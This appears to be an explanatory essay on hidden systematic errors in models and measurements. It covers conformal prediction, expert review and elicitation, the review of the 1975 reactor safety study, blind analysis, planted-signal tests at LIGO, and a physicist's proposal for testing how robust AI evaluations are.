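Conformal prediction bases an interval's width on a model's errors in test cases, so nobody has to suspect a particular fault. Suppose an engineer tests a model on 99 cases that it was not fitted to and sorts the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. The engineer then gives every new prediction a margin equal to the 90th error on the list. If a new case comes from the same source as the test cases, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list, so it has a 90 percent chance of being within the margin (ignoring ties).

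This argument works however wrong the model is, because a biased model has larger errors on the test cases and so gets wider intervals. But the guarantee has three limits even when conditions stay the same. First, it is an average over all cases, so intervals that cover 90 percent of outcomes overall might cover 98 percent in the hills and 82 percent in the valleys. Second, it applies to recorded outcomes, so if a rain gauge sits under a leaking gutter, the intervals would cover the inflated readings and not the true rainfall. Third, it requires known outcomes, so the method could not give an interval for a black hole's mass unless astronomers already knew the masses of many similar black holes.

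The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because a new error is no longer equally likely to take any place on the list. For example, if an engineer models O'Hagan's machine using the line with a slope of 0.565 and tests it at efforts up to 4, the 90 percent margin is about ±0.42, mostly because of noise. At an effort of 6, the line is 0.39 too high, and only about 55 percent of readings fall within the margin. At an effort of 8, the line is 0.81 too high, and about 6 percent of readings fall within the margin.

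Statisticians can reweight the test cases if new cases come from the same range as the test cases but in different proportions, for example if people start using the machine mostly at efforts between 3 and 4. But if nobody has tested the model above an effort of 4, there are no measured errors to reweight for an effort of 8.

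## What can domain experts find, and how reliable are they?

Domain experts can often find missing processes, impossible outputs and poor assumptions, because they know things about a system that are not in the model. They are less reliable at noticing everything a model leaves out and at judging the size of an error. Even after a careful review, they may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is too high or too low.

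Experts can use what they know about the system itself, whereas a spread measure uses only the model's output. Someone who has visited the rain gauge in the earlier example may have seen the leaking gutter above it.

Some experts know about a process that a model lacks. A bus driver may know that one steep street slows every bus when it is icy, which records from a mild winter would not show. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024) reports that early in the pandemic, scientists raised the possibility of new variants of the virus. The alpha variant, which emerged in England in November 2020, was 30 percent more transmissible, so a model that kept the original transmission rate would tend to predict too few infections. Experts can also recognise impossible results. A farmer would reject a forecast in which a crop loses more water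 than the rain, irrigation and soil could supply.

According to Thorén and Gerlee, modellers may leave out a process because it is outside their expertise, because it is so uncertain that including it would destabilise the model, or because the type of model cannot represent it. None of these reasons implies that the process has a small effect, so it makes sense to ask people outside the modelling team what the model omits.

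### How to review a model

Suppose the bus company from the earlier example asks a driver, a dispatcher and a traffic engineer to review its model, which predicts journey times from distance and average speed.

First, the modeller lists the model's assumptions, including those that seem too obvious to mention. This model assumes that passengers board instantly, that traffic is the same at all hours, and that speeds measured in winter are typical of the whole year. A standard checklist can help modellers avoid overlooking sources of uncertainty. *Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines* (Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues, 2022) audited seven scientific fields and found that none fully considered all of these sources.

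Next, each reviewer judges how much each assumption affects the predictions, and in which direction. They do this separately so that the first or most senior person to speak doesn't influence the others. The table shows their judgements in minutes. A minus sign means the assumption makes predictions too short.

| Assumption | Driver | Dispatcher | Engineer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers board instantly | −5 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
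| Traffic is the same at all hours | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Winter speeds are typical | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Adding the averages suggests that predictions are 4.5 minutes too short. If the three averages have standard uncertainties of 1, 1 and 0.5 minutes, and their errors are independent, the total has a standard uncertainty of √(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 minutes. The company could use these figures as its starting assumption about the discrepancy when it fits the model to data.

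The modeller then shows the reviewers predictions for extreme inputs. For a journey of 300 metres at 18 km/h, the model predicts one minute, even if 60 schoolchildren are waiting to board. The driver would see immediately that this is impossible, although the same fault might be hard to notice in a prediction of 42 minutes for an ordinary journey.

The reviewers also consider what would make the model wrong. In an exercise often called a premortem, they might imagine that next year's predictions have turned out 10 minutes too short and write down what could have happened. Past failures can suggest ideas. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists several things experts have overlooked. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people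 to build on flood plains, and the average yearly damage rose.

Finally, the company tests each suspicion. If boarding adds 4 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the average from 25 timed journeys would have a standard error of only 0.4 minutes. The model's errors should also be larger on journeys with more passengers. If they aren't, the reviewers may be wrong about boarding.

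### Pedigree scores and sensitivity auditing

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed NUSAP, a system for describing how well supported a number is. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the boarding time, the numeral is 4, the unit is minutes and the spread is ±1. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, and the pedigree describes where the number came from.

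Reviewers often score an assumption's pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as how directly someone measured the quantity, how much data there is, how sound the method was and whether anyone has checked the result independently. An estimate based on three people's recollections might score 1 for data and 0 for checking. The modeller can then start by investigating the assumptions that have low scores and a large influence on the output.

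A low pedigree score does not show the size or direction of an error, and an estimate with a high score can still be wrong. The 1935 measurement of the speed of light would have scored well despite its large error, because it used many direct readings and other laboratories seemed to confirm it.

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing, which examines the whole modelling process. Auditors ask who commissioned the model and why, which assumptions its makers left unstated, whether the results look more precise than they are, and whether the model answers the right question. For the irrigation models that Puy and colleagues studied, an auditor would ask why the modeller chose a particular water-loss equation from about 50.

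### Do experts notice what is missing?

A reviewer who sees only a list of a model's assumptions may not notice what is missing. Slovic and colleagues tested this in an experiment first published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems".

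The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many delays each branch caused. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw it without three of the named branches. If the second group had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those delays to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

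The table shows the share of delays that people put under "all other problems". The expected share is the total that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "other".

| Group and missing branches | People | "Other" in full tree | Expected "other" | Actual "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
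| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Both groups gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. For example, when the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43 percent.

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the figures suggest that the mechanics did noticeably better. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16 percent. The comparison is rough because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, and because the expected shares come from other people's estimates, not records of real breakdowns. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*,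 also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, though they still did not fully adjust for missing branches.

How a modeller presents a list can also affect people's judgements. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the 1978 paper, reports that people thought a branch was more important when they saw it as two branches. Slovic and colleagues add that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A reviewer could therefore underestimate the total error as well as misjudge its causes.

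Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Roughly, people may be unable to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Reviewers can guard against all three by writing their own list of causes before they see the modeller's, agreeing on what each category covers, and treating the modeller's list as a draft. Even then, a review that finds no omissions is only weak evidence that there are none.

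### How accurate are experts' estimates?

People are often too confident in their estimates. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73 percent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, which correspond to a 99 percent chance of being right, and 90 percent of the time when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more. Another group did somewhat better after a 20-minute lesson on probability and calibration, but was still right only 83 percent of the time at odds of 50 to 1 or more.

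Experts can make the same mistake in their own fields. In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If errors were independent, seven well-calibrated ranges would all miss only once in 128 cases. But the engineers were predicting the same event, and their training may have led them to similar assumptions, so their seven misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than misses in seven separate tests would be.

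Experts can check their confidence against records of similar cases. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted certainty that they had solved the many problems that arose during construction. The engineers would have done better to start from the rate of 1 in 300 and adjust it for the problems at that site.

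The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before relying on them. The experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 known answers, about 1 should fall below the low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value.

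Suppose the counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3 for expert A and 6, 4, 4 and 6 for expert B. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed shares to the expected ones, using natural logarithms, is 0.15 for A and 0.75 for B. The method multiplies these by twice the number of questions, which gives 6.1 and 30. A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom converts these figures into the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. This probability is the expert's calibration score, about 0.1 for A and about 1 in 700,000 for B.

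An expert's weight in the combined estimate is their calibration score multiplied by a score that rewards narrow ranges. Calibration scores can differ by factors of many thousands, while narrowness scores usually differ much less, so B cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrower ranges. Experts below a chosen calibration score usually get no weight.

Martini (2021), in *Models and Experts*, describes how researchers applied this method to the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. The volcano became active in 1995, and the authorities had to decide whether to evacuate people. The scientists there had sophisticated monitoring equipment but disagreed widely about what the volcano would do next.

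Organisers who use the method must assume that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. The test scores also can't reveal an error that every expert makes on a real question, such as overlooking the same process.

Other methods rely more on discussion. In the Sheffield framework, experts make their own judgements, discuss their reasons, and then agree on a probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also starts with private estimates. The experts see one another's answers, discuss the differences and privately revise their own, and the organisers average the results. Discussion lets an expert who knows about a missing process tell the others, whereas averaging the first estimates might lose that knowledge. IDEA's private second round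 makes it easier for an expert to disagree with the group.

### The review of the 1975 reactor safety study

Reviews of a nuclear safety study show what experts can find and what they may be unable to settle. In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. No commercial reactor had ever had a core melt, so Rasmussen's team could not calculate its frequency from past accidents. They estimated how often individual components would fail and combined these estimates using fault trees and event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a first failure.

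After the draft was released in August 1974, Henry Kendall and Sidney Moglewer reviewed it for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club. According to *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974), they estimated that the risk of an accident in the early 1980s was more than 400 times higher than the draft stated.

A study group from the American Physical Society examined the draft's estimates of an accident's consequences. Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety* (1975) reports that, for the same releases of radiation, the group expected substantially more long-term harm than the draft did. Much of the difference came from people who would keep living on land too lightly contaminated for the draft to assume an evacuation. The group had not reviewed the whole study, and it noted that substantial revisions were under consideration.

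The final version appeared in October 1975. Two years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, set up a seven-person review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved. Its findings are in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

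The clearest flaw they describe is in the probability that three adjacent control rods would all fail. Operators use these rods to shut down the reactor. The study put the chance of one rod failing at 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and then considered two simple models. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

If all three fail in 1 percent of the cases in which one does, the chance is

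10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

Rasmussen's team multiplied these two results and took the square root, which gives 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 500 times higher. Nothing about reactors justified choosing one calculation over the other. The reviewers thought the lower result, 10⁻¹², was absurd, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Using only the combined figure also left out the millionfold difference between the two models, so later steps in the calculation did not account for that uncertainty.

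Operating experience provided a rough check on the study's estimate. In 659 reactor-years of operation, tests had found one shutdown system that did not work, at a US-designed reactor in Germany, which gives about 0.0015 failures per reactor-year. If such a fault typically lasts two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the chance that the system is broken when operators need it is about 0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006. This was four to five times the study's estimate.

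Lewis and colleagues also faulted the study for examining only two reactors in detail and applying the results to 98 others. One of the two had a device that automatically switched off its recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated chance of a core melt tenfold if the reactor failed to shut down in an emergency. Many other reactors lacked this device in 1975. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the risk.

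Slovic and colleagues describe how a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. A calculation that treated the systems as independent would have made this seem almost impossible.

Some of the study's other choices made the risk look too high. The team gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as operators had done at Browns Ferry, and it used many of the deliberately cautious assumptions common in regulation. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low overall, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of 5 in either direction, was too small. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen probably agreed.

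Other reviewers were more definite about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. It also concluded that the study could not have underestimated the risk by a factor of 4 or more. EPRI is the research institute of the US electricity industry, while the Union of Concerned Scientists was a prominent critic of nuclear power. Their estimates are not strictly comparable because Kendall and Moglewer had reviewed the draft, but such a large disagreement suggests that judgements about the direction of the error deserved much less confidence than the finding that the study's range was too narrow.

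In response to the review, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979 and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. It also said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a minor fault and a small loss of coolant, and operators made it worse by repeatedly misdiagnosing the problem. The study had named minor disturbances, small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that regulators were not giving these risks enough attention.

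The study had estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 1,000 reactor-years is about 5 percent, so the accident is some evidence that the estimate was too low, though a single accident cannot settle the question. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk, much as Lewis and colleagues had expected.

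### When experts and models depend on each other

Modellers often use expert judgement to build their models, so experts are not always independent of the models they review. Martini describes this in models of epidemics. One early choice is whether to assume that people who recover become immune. In an SIR model (susceptible, infective, removed) they do, while in an SIS model (susceptible, infective, susceptible) they can catch the disease again. Suppose each infected person would at first infect two others. In the simplest SIR model, about 80 percent of people eventually catch the disease and the epidemic then ends. In the simplest SIS model, it never ends, and half the population is infected at any time.

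At the start of a new epidemic, modellers have little data on reinfection, so they rely on experts, who reason partly by analogy with similar viruses. Modellers also need experts to estimate quantities such as how many people will follow social distancing rules. After running the model, they need experts to judge whether the results are reasonable and what they mean for policy. Martini therefore describes expert judgement as both the start and the end of modelling a pandemic.

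This makes agreement between a model and an expert harder to interpret. Martini describes how researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked experts which combination of measures such as hand hygiene and masks they preferred, and compared the answers with 1,000 runs of two linked models. Martini presents such comparisons as a form of independent validation, which they can be if the experts know things that the modellers did not use. But if the experts and modellers relied on the same experience of past influenza, they could share an error, as related climate models can.

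Experts may also trust a model too little. Martini cites a long line of research, beginning with the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s, in which simple formulas often predicted people's behaviour better than clinicians did. In a 1965 study by Lewis Goldberg, a rule that added three scores from a personality test and subtracted two others distinguished psychotic from neurotic patients better than clinicians did. Experts who can overrule such a formula tend to do so too often. They overestimate how many cases are real exceptions, such as a person who goes to the cinema every week but will miss a trip because of a broken leg.

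That research is a good argument against letting experts freely adjust individual predictions, but a model's assumptions still need review. Researchers could test Goldberg's rule against known diagnoses, but no such test was possible for the chance of a core melt in 1975, or for the effect of a new virus in its first weeks. Martini accepts this limit and recommends leaving a task to a model where it has clearly outperformed experts. Elsewhere, modellers could ask experts to record their reasons whenever they overrule a model, and later check whether the expert or the model was closer.

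The people who built a model know its details best, but they may find it hard to criticise. Lewis and colleagues found that some of the regulator's staff had developed something close to a "siege mentality" and were still stubbornly defending the control-rod calculation. Lewis and colleagues had some sympathy, because the staff received so many poor objections. They complained that a peer comment in debates about reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Asking critics to propose a test for each objection would help the builders recognise the good ones.

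Outside reviewers also need a model they can understand. Lewis and colleagues found it very difficult to follow any calculation through the reactor study, and they thought this had weakened its original peer review. The builders can explain each step, while people with no stake in the model judge whether the steps are sound.

Choosing reviewers from several fields reduces the risk that they all share a blind spot. Early advice on COVID-19 came mostly from doctors and epidemiologists, which Martini considers reasonable for a time when hospitals were being overrun. Over a longer period, a group of only health professionals could have overlooked how people would respond to restrictions. Martini also warns against adding people who know too little about the problem. A bus company might learn more from a driver, a dispatcher and a traffic engineer than from three drivers, but a fourth reviewer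 who had never studied or used the buses would probably add little.

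## Which changes of method expose a hidden error?

People can expose a hidden error without guessing its source by changing how they reach the answer. They can use a second method that fails for different reasons, vary conditions that should not matter, or test the whole procedure on a case with a known answer. Blind analysis also helps because it hides the result from the people working on it, so they can't stop looking for errors as soon as they get the answer they expect.

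### A second method

Suppose an agency estimates a region's wheat harvest from rainfall. Its model gives a yield of 5.1 tonnes per hectare, and the official land register lists 110,000 hectares of wheat, so the estimate is 561,000 tonnes. A second team measures the yield from satellite images, gets 5.0 tonnes per hectare and uses the same register to estimate 550,000 tonnes. The two results agree to within 2 percent. But the register still includes 10,000 hectares that farmers have abandoned. If the satellite yield is right, the true harvest is 500,000 tonnes, and both estimates are at least 10 percent too high. Weighing the grain that arrives at the mills would reveal the error, because that method does not use the register.

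Two methods are independent if the error of one gives no information about the error of the other, which different equipment alone does not guarantee. One check is to list every input and assumption behind each estimate and ask whether a fault in any of them would shift both results in the same direction. Teams using the two methods also need to work without seeing each other's results, since measurements of the speed of light by different methods in the 1930s seem to have drifted towards the same wrong value.

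Agreement between two methods is much more informative when their faults are independent. Suppose each method has a 70 percent chance of being sound and a 30 percent chance of a fault that shifts its result by up to 10 units in either direction. Ignoring random error, a single method has a 27 percent chance of being off by more than 1 unit. If two independent methods agree to within 1 unit, that chance falls to about 1.5 percent, because two unrelated faults rarely cause the same shift. If the only possible fault is in something both methods use, they agree whether or not it is present, and the chance stays at 27 percent.

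US intelligence agencies often require at least two independent ways of characterising an event such as an attack, a practice called "dual phenomenology", according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). For a missile launch, the two might be a satellite that detects the engine's heat and a radar that tracks the missile. The National Academies warn that the two reports may not be entirely independent unless analysts fully understand the sources of uncertainty, and that systematic error is then still possible. They list biases, unrecognised assumptions and cultural perspectives among the common causes, and add that analysts may be leaving out relevant variables. For example, if the people who interpret the satellite data and those who interpret the radar data all expect an attack, both groups may read ambiguous signals as one.

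Researchers at LIGO, a US observatory, faced a clear failure of independence. LIGO detects gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as merging black holes. Its sites in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, are about 3,000 km apart, and a real wave reaches both within about a hundredth of a second. Researchers estimate how often noise imitates this by shifting one site's record by several seconds and counting the coincidences that remain, which must be accidental.

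In the 2000s, Hanford had two detectors that shared a vacuum enclosure and had some of their optical parts close together (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026, *GW070605*). A passing lorry might disturb both at once. Shifting one detector's record in time would remove that coincidence from the count, so noise would seem to imitate waves less often than it really did. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) therefore excluded the periods when only the two Hanford detectors were running.

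Comparing two methods cannot expose an error they share, just as comparing the models in an ensemble cannot. When the two methods disagree, people need further evidence to tell which is wrong.

### Turning a systematic error into a random one

Experimenters can sometimes vary the conditions so that an error no longer has a fixed direction. Westphal, Hepach and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measurement of Gravitational Coupling between Millimeter-Sized Masses*, when they measured the gravitational pull between two gold spheres, each about 2 mm across and about 90 mg. When the spheres' centres are 2.5 mm apart, the force between them is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons. A person standing 2.5 metres away pulls on a sphere just as hard, and so does a typical Vienna tram 50 metres from the building. No shield blocks gravity, and the researchers could not have recorded the movements of every vehicle and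 pedestrian.

They attached one sphere to the end of a 4 cm glass bar, with a similar sphere at the other end as a counterweight, and hung the bar from a glass fibre about 4 micrometres thick. A pull on the first sphere twisted the fibre, and they measured the twist with a reflected laser beam. They then moved another sphere, the source, back and forth by about 3 mm once every 79 seconds and looked for a force that rose and fell with the same period.

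Suppose, for illustration, that the source pulls with 9 units of force when near and 2 when far, and that a parked tram adds 5 units throughout. The readings are 14 and 7, and their difference is 7, the same as it would be without the tram. A moving tram does affect the difference, but its timetable is unrelated to the 79-second cycle. It sometimes adds to the near reading and sometimes to the far one, so its effect averages towards zero over many cycles. If the source had stayed still, the traffic's average pull, which is not zero, would have remained in the readings however long the experiment lasted.

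Isaac uses this experiment as an example of turning a systematic error into noise, which physicists can then reduce by repeating the measurement. The counterweight also helps reduce the error. Westphal and colleagues say their apparatus is insensitive to distant sources such as trams because these pull both ends of the bar almost equally and so hardly twist the fibre.

The researchers took 350 hours of measurements, many of them degraded by daytime noise, and calculated the gravitational constant as 6.04 ± 0.06, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². This is about 9 percent below the accepted value of 6.674. The gap is more than ten times the statistical uncertainty, but the systematic uncertainties the researchers had identified were large enough to cover it.

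This method does not remove errors that vary in step with the source. An electric charge on the test sphere, for example, attracts the source more strongly when the source is near. Even after the researchers had removed most of the charge, the electric force was about three times as strong as gravity, and they needed a metal shield to reduce it to below 3 percent of gravity. An error in the distance also repeats in every cycle. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so if the spheres were always 3 percent further apart than the researchers thought, the force would be about 6 percent weaker than expected.

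The researchers had one check for such errors that did not require guessing their cause. They ran the mechanism for 8.5 hours without the source sphere attached and saw no response. A response would have shown that something other than the sphere's gravity was varying in step with the mechanism. But they note that matching the main experiment's sensitivity would have taken weeks.

### Random assignment

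Medical researchers use the same idea when they assign patients to treatments at random. Suppose fit patients recover from an illness in 10 days and frail ones in 16, with or without a new drug. If doctors choose who gets the drug, 70 percent of the treated patients might be fit, compared with 30 percent of the untreated. The treated group then recovers in 11.8 days on average and the untreated group in 14.2, so the drug seems to shorten recovery by 2.4 days, and adding more patients does not correct the error.

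If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, one group may still be fitter by chance, but each group is equally likely to be the fitter one. With 100 patients in each group, half of them fit on average, the difference in average recovery time has a standard error of about 0.4 days. With 10,000 in each group, it is about 0.04 days. Random assignment lets the usual standard error formula account for differences in fitness between the groups, which it would otherwise miss. This works even if nobody has thought of fitness, because variation in fitness adds to the scatter of recovery times within each group.

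Random assignment does not help with errors that come with the treatment itself. For example, patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better for that reason alone. A trial's result can also be right for its own patients but wrong for older or sicker people outside it.

Modellers can also randomise their choices, as Puy and colleagues did with two water-loss equations. But the average of the results is right only if the errors from the different choices cancel.

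### Seryakov's proposal for AI evaluations

Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN who now studies AI behaviour, argues that researchers who evaluate AI models should look for systematic effects as physicists do. Researchers would list the conditions they believe should not affect a result and then vary each one. If the result changes, they can add the change to the stated uncertainty or limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested.

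Seryakov tried this while studying whether a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays poker differently depending on its opponent's name. The model always had the same weak hand, a queen and a four, and received no information about the opponent except the name. Seryakov first compared one male name with one female name, found a difference and concluded that the model was sexist.

Seryakov then tried ten names, with 400 runs for each and 1,000 runs with no name. The model played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma, so the opponent's sex did not explain the pattern. Seryakov then raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 1. Different names now affected the model's play, and some of the effects changed direction. The only conclusion left was that names affect how the model plays.

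Some of the changes between names could be due to chance. If the model raises its bet about half the time, the difference between 400 runs with a name and 1,000 without one has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Ten names at two temperatures make 20 comparisons, and about one would show a difference of more than two standard errors even if names had no effect. The example still shows how a fixed choice can act as a systematic error. Running the first two names thousands more times would have measured the difference between them more precisely without showing that the explanation was wrong.

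Seryakov gives no general formula for the extra uncertainty and calls the work "an art". One suggestion is to use the highest and lowest results; another, for independent effects, is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Either way, the number depends on which alternatives the researcher tried. At a workshop recorded by BIRS (2023), a Canadian research station, physicists and statisticians discussed whether the difference between methods can measure systematic bias at all.

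The proposal requires less foresight than correcting for a known fault, because a researcher can vary the opponent's name without a theory of why it would matter. But it cannot expose an error from a condition that nobody varies. Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths. A person who owned only one could have measured a cube a hundred times without noticing the discrepancy.

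### Blind analysis

Blind analysis guards against looking for faults only until a result matches the accepted value, a habit that may have misled people measuring the speed of light. Suppose the true value is 50, the accepted value is 48, and two faults in an apparatus lower its result by 3 and by 2. A team that can see its result may fix the larger fault, get 48, and stop looking before it finds the smaller one.

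Now suppose someone outside the team secretly adds 7.3 to all the data. The team sees 52.3 at first and 55.3 after fixing the larger fault. They can't tell from either number whether they are close to the accepted value, so they continue through their planned checks, find the second fault and reach 57.3. Once they agree to make no more changes, the outsider reveals the offset, and they subtract it to get 50.

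The blinding offset does not affect the scatter of the data or the differences between runs, so the team can still check whether Monday's results agree with Tuesday's. A systematic shift also leaves the scatter unchanged, which is why variance cannot reveal it.

Isaac describes an elaborate version at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, where researchers measured how muons, heavier relatives of the electron, behave in a magnetic field. The measurement depended on precise timing, so an outsider changed the clock's rate by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with an additional secret offset. These six offsets stayed in place until every group had finalised its result, so no group could steer its result towards another's. The researchers removed the clock offset only after they had compared the results and decided to publish, so they could not steer towards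 earlier measurements or theoretical predictions either.

Blinding seems to work by removing the target that researchers might otherwise aim for. Isaac argues that it turns their bias into noise, much as Westphal and colleagues turned outside gravity into noise by moving a sphere. The comparison is only partly right, because an experiment usually has only one secret offset. The sphere moved through thousands of cycles, so the effects of traffic could average out.

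Another form of blinding hides the data instead of shifting them. According to *Search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first year* (2009), LIGO's analysts chose all their rules for selecting signals using simulations and time-shifted records, which should contain no real coincidences. They looked at the unshifted data only afterwards, so they could not adjust the rules to keep or remove a particular event.

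Blind analysis does not expose faults in an apparatus or a model. If the team in the example never found the second fault, its final result would be 48, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the error. NIST, the US measurement institute, describes how the physicist Stephan Schlamminger ended a ten-year blind measurement of the gravitational constant by opening an envelope. His team had reused equipment from an earlier measurement by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, with several modifications. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) reports a value a few hundredths of a percent lower than the earlier one, a difference several times the new measurement's stated uncertainty. Repeating the measurement therefore showed that at least one of the two results very probably has an error that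 its team did not find.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, people run a case with a known answer through the whole procedure and check whether they get that answer. At LIGO, a small team could secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, and the analysts did not know when or whether this would happen. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the aim was to test how people made decisions about a possible signal as well as how they analysed the data.

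On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared at both LIGO sites. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how the analysts calculated the chance that it was noise. They shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of 5 seconds to get the equivalent of 200,000 years of accidental coincidences. Five were at least as strong as the signal, or one every 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, a false alarm in any of them was about six times as likely, or one every 7,000 years. The analysts also checked seismometers, microphones and other sensors and found no disturbance that could explain the signal.

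The small team then revealed that it had planted the signal. The search had passed the test, but the analysts' estimates of the source's properties varied significantly with the theoretical waveform they assumed. The combined ranges from all the waveforms were consistent with most of the planted values. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) traces some of the puzzles in these estimates to the planted signal itself, which the small team had created with slightly out-of-date software.

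In an earlier test, the small team planted a signal while the ground at Livingston was shaking. A data-quality rule excluded that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. The analysts had planned a second search with looser rules, and it found the signal. But they had learned about the planted signal before they ran that search, so they never tested their full follow-up procedure blind.

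Planted signals can also cause errors if people lose track of them. Fong and colleagues reanalysed old LIGO data with modern software and found a signal from June 2007 that looked like two neutron stars merging. Only the Livingston detector had been running, and the earlier software could not search data from a single detector. The new software estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. The researchers later found that someone had planted the signal without listing it in the public records. The estimate may well have been right about noise, but it did not account for unrecorded tests.

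A planted signal tests only the steps it passes through. The small team that planted signals at LIGO had to calculate what a merger's signal would look like, and the analysts searched for signals using similar calculations. If the theory behind both calculations were wrong about real mergers, the analysts could find every planted signal and still miss real ones.

If a modeller tests a coarse model on artificial data generated from that same model, a successful test shows only that the fitting procedure works. To expose an error caused by detail the model leaves out, the artificial data must include that detail. For example, a model that squares a county's average input would pass if every field in the artificial county had the same input, but fail if the inputs varied. Modellers can include only the details that someone has thought of, so it is also worth testing the model on real cases with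 measured answers, such as a county whose harvest has been weighed.

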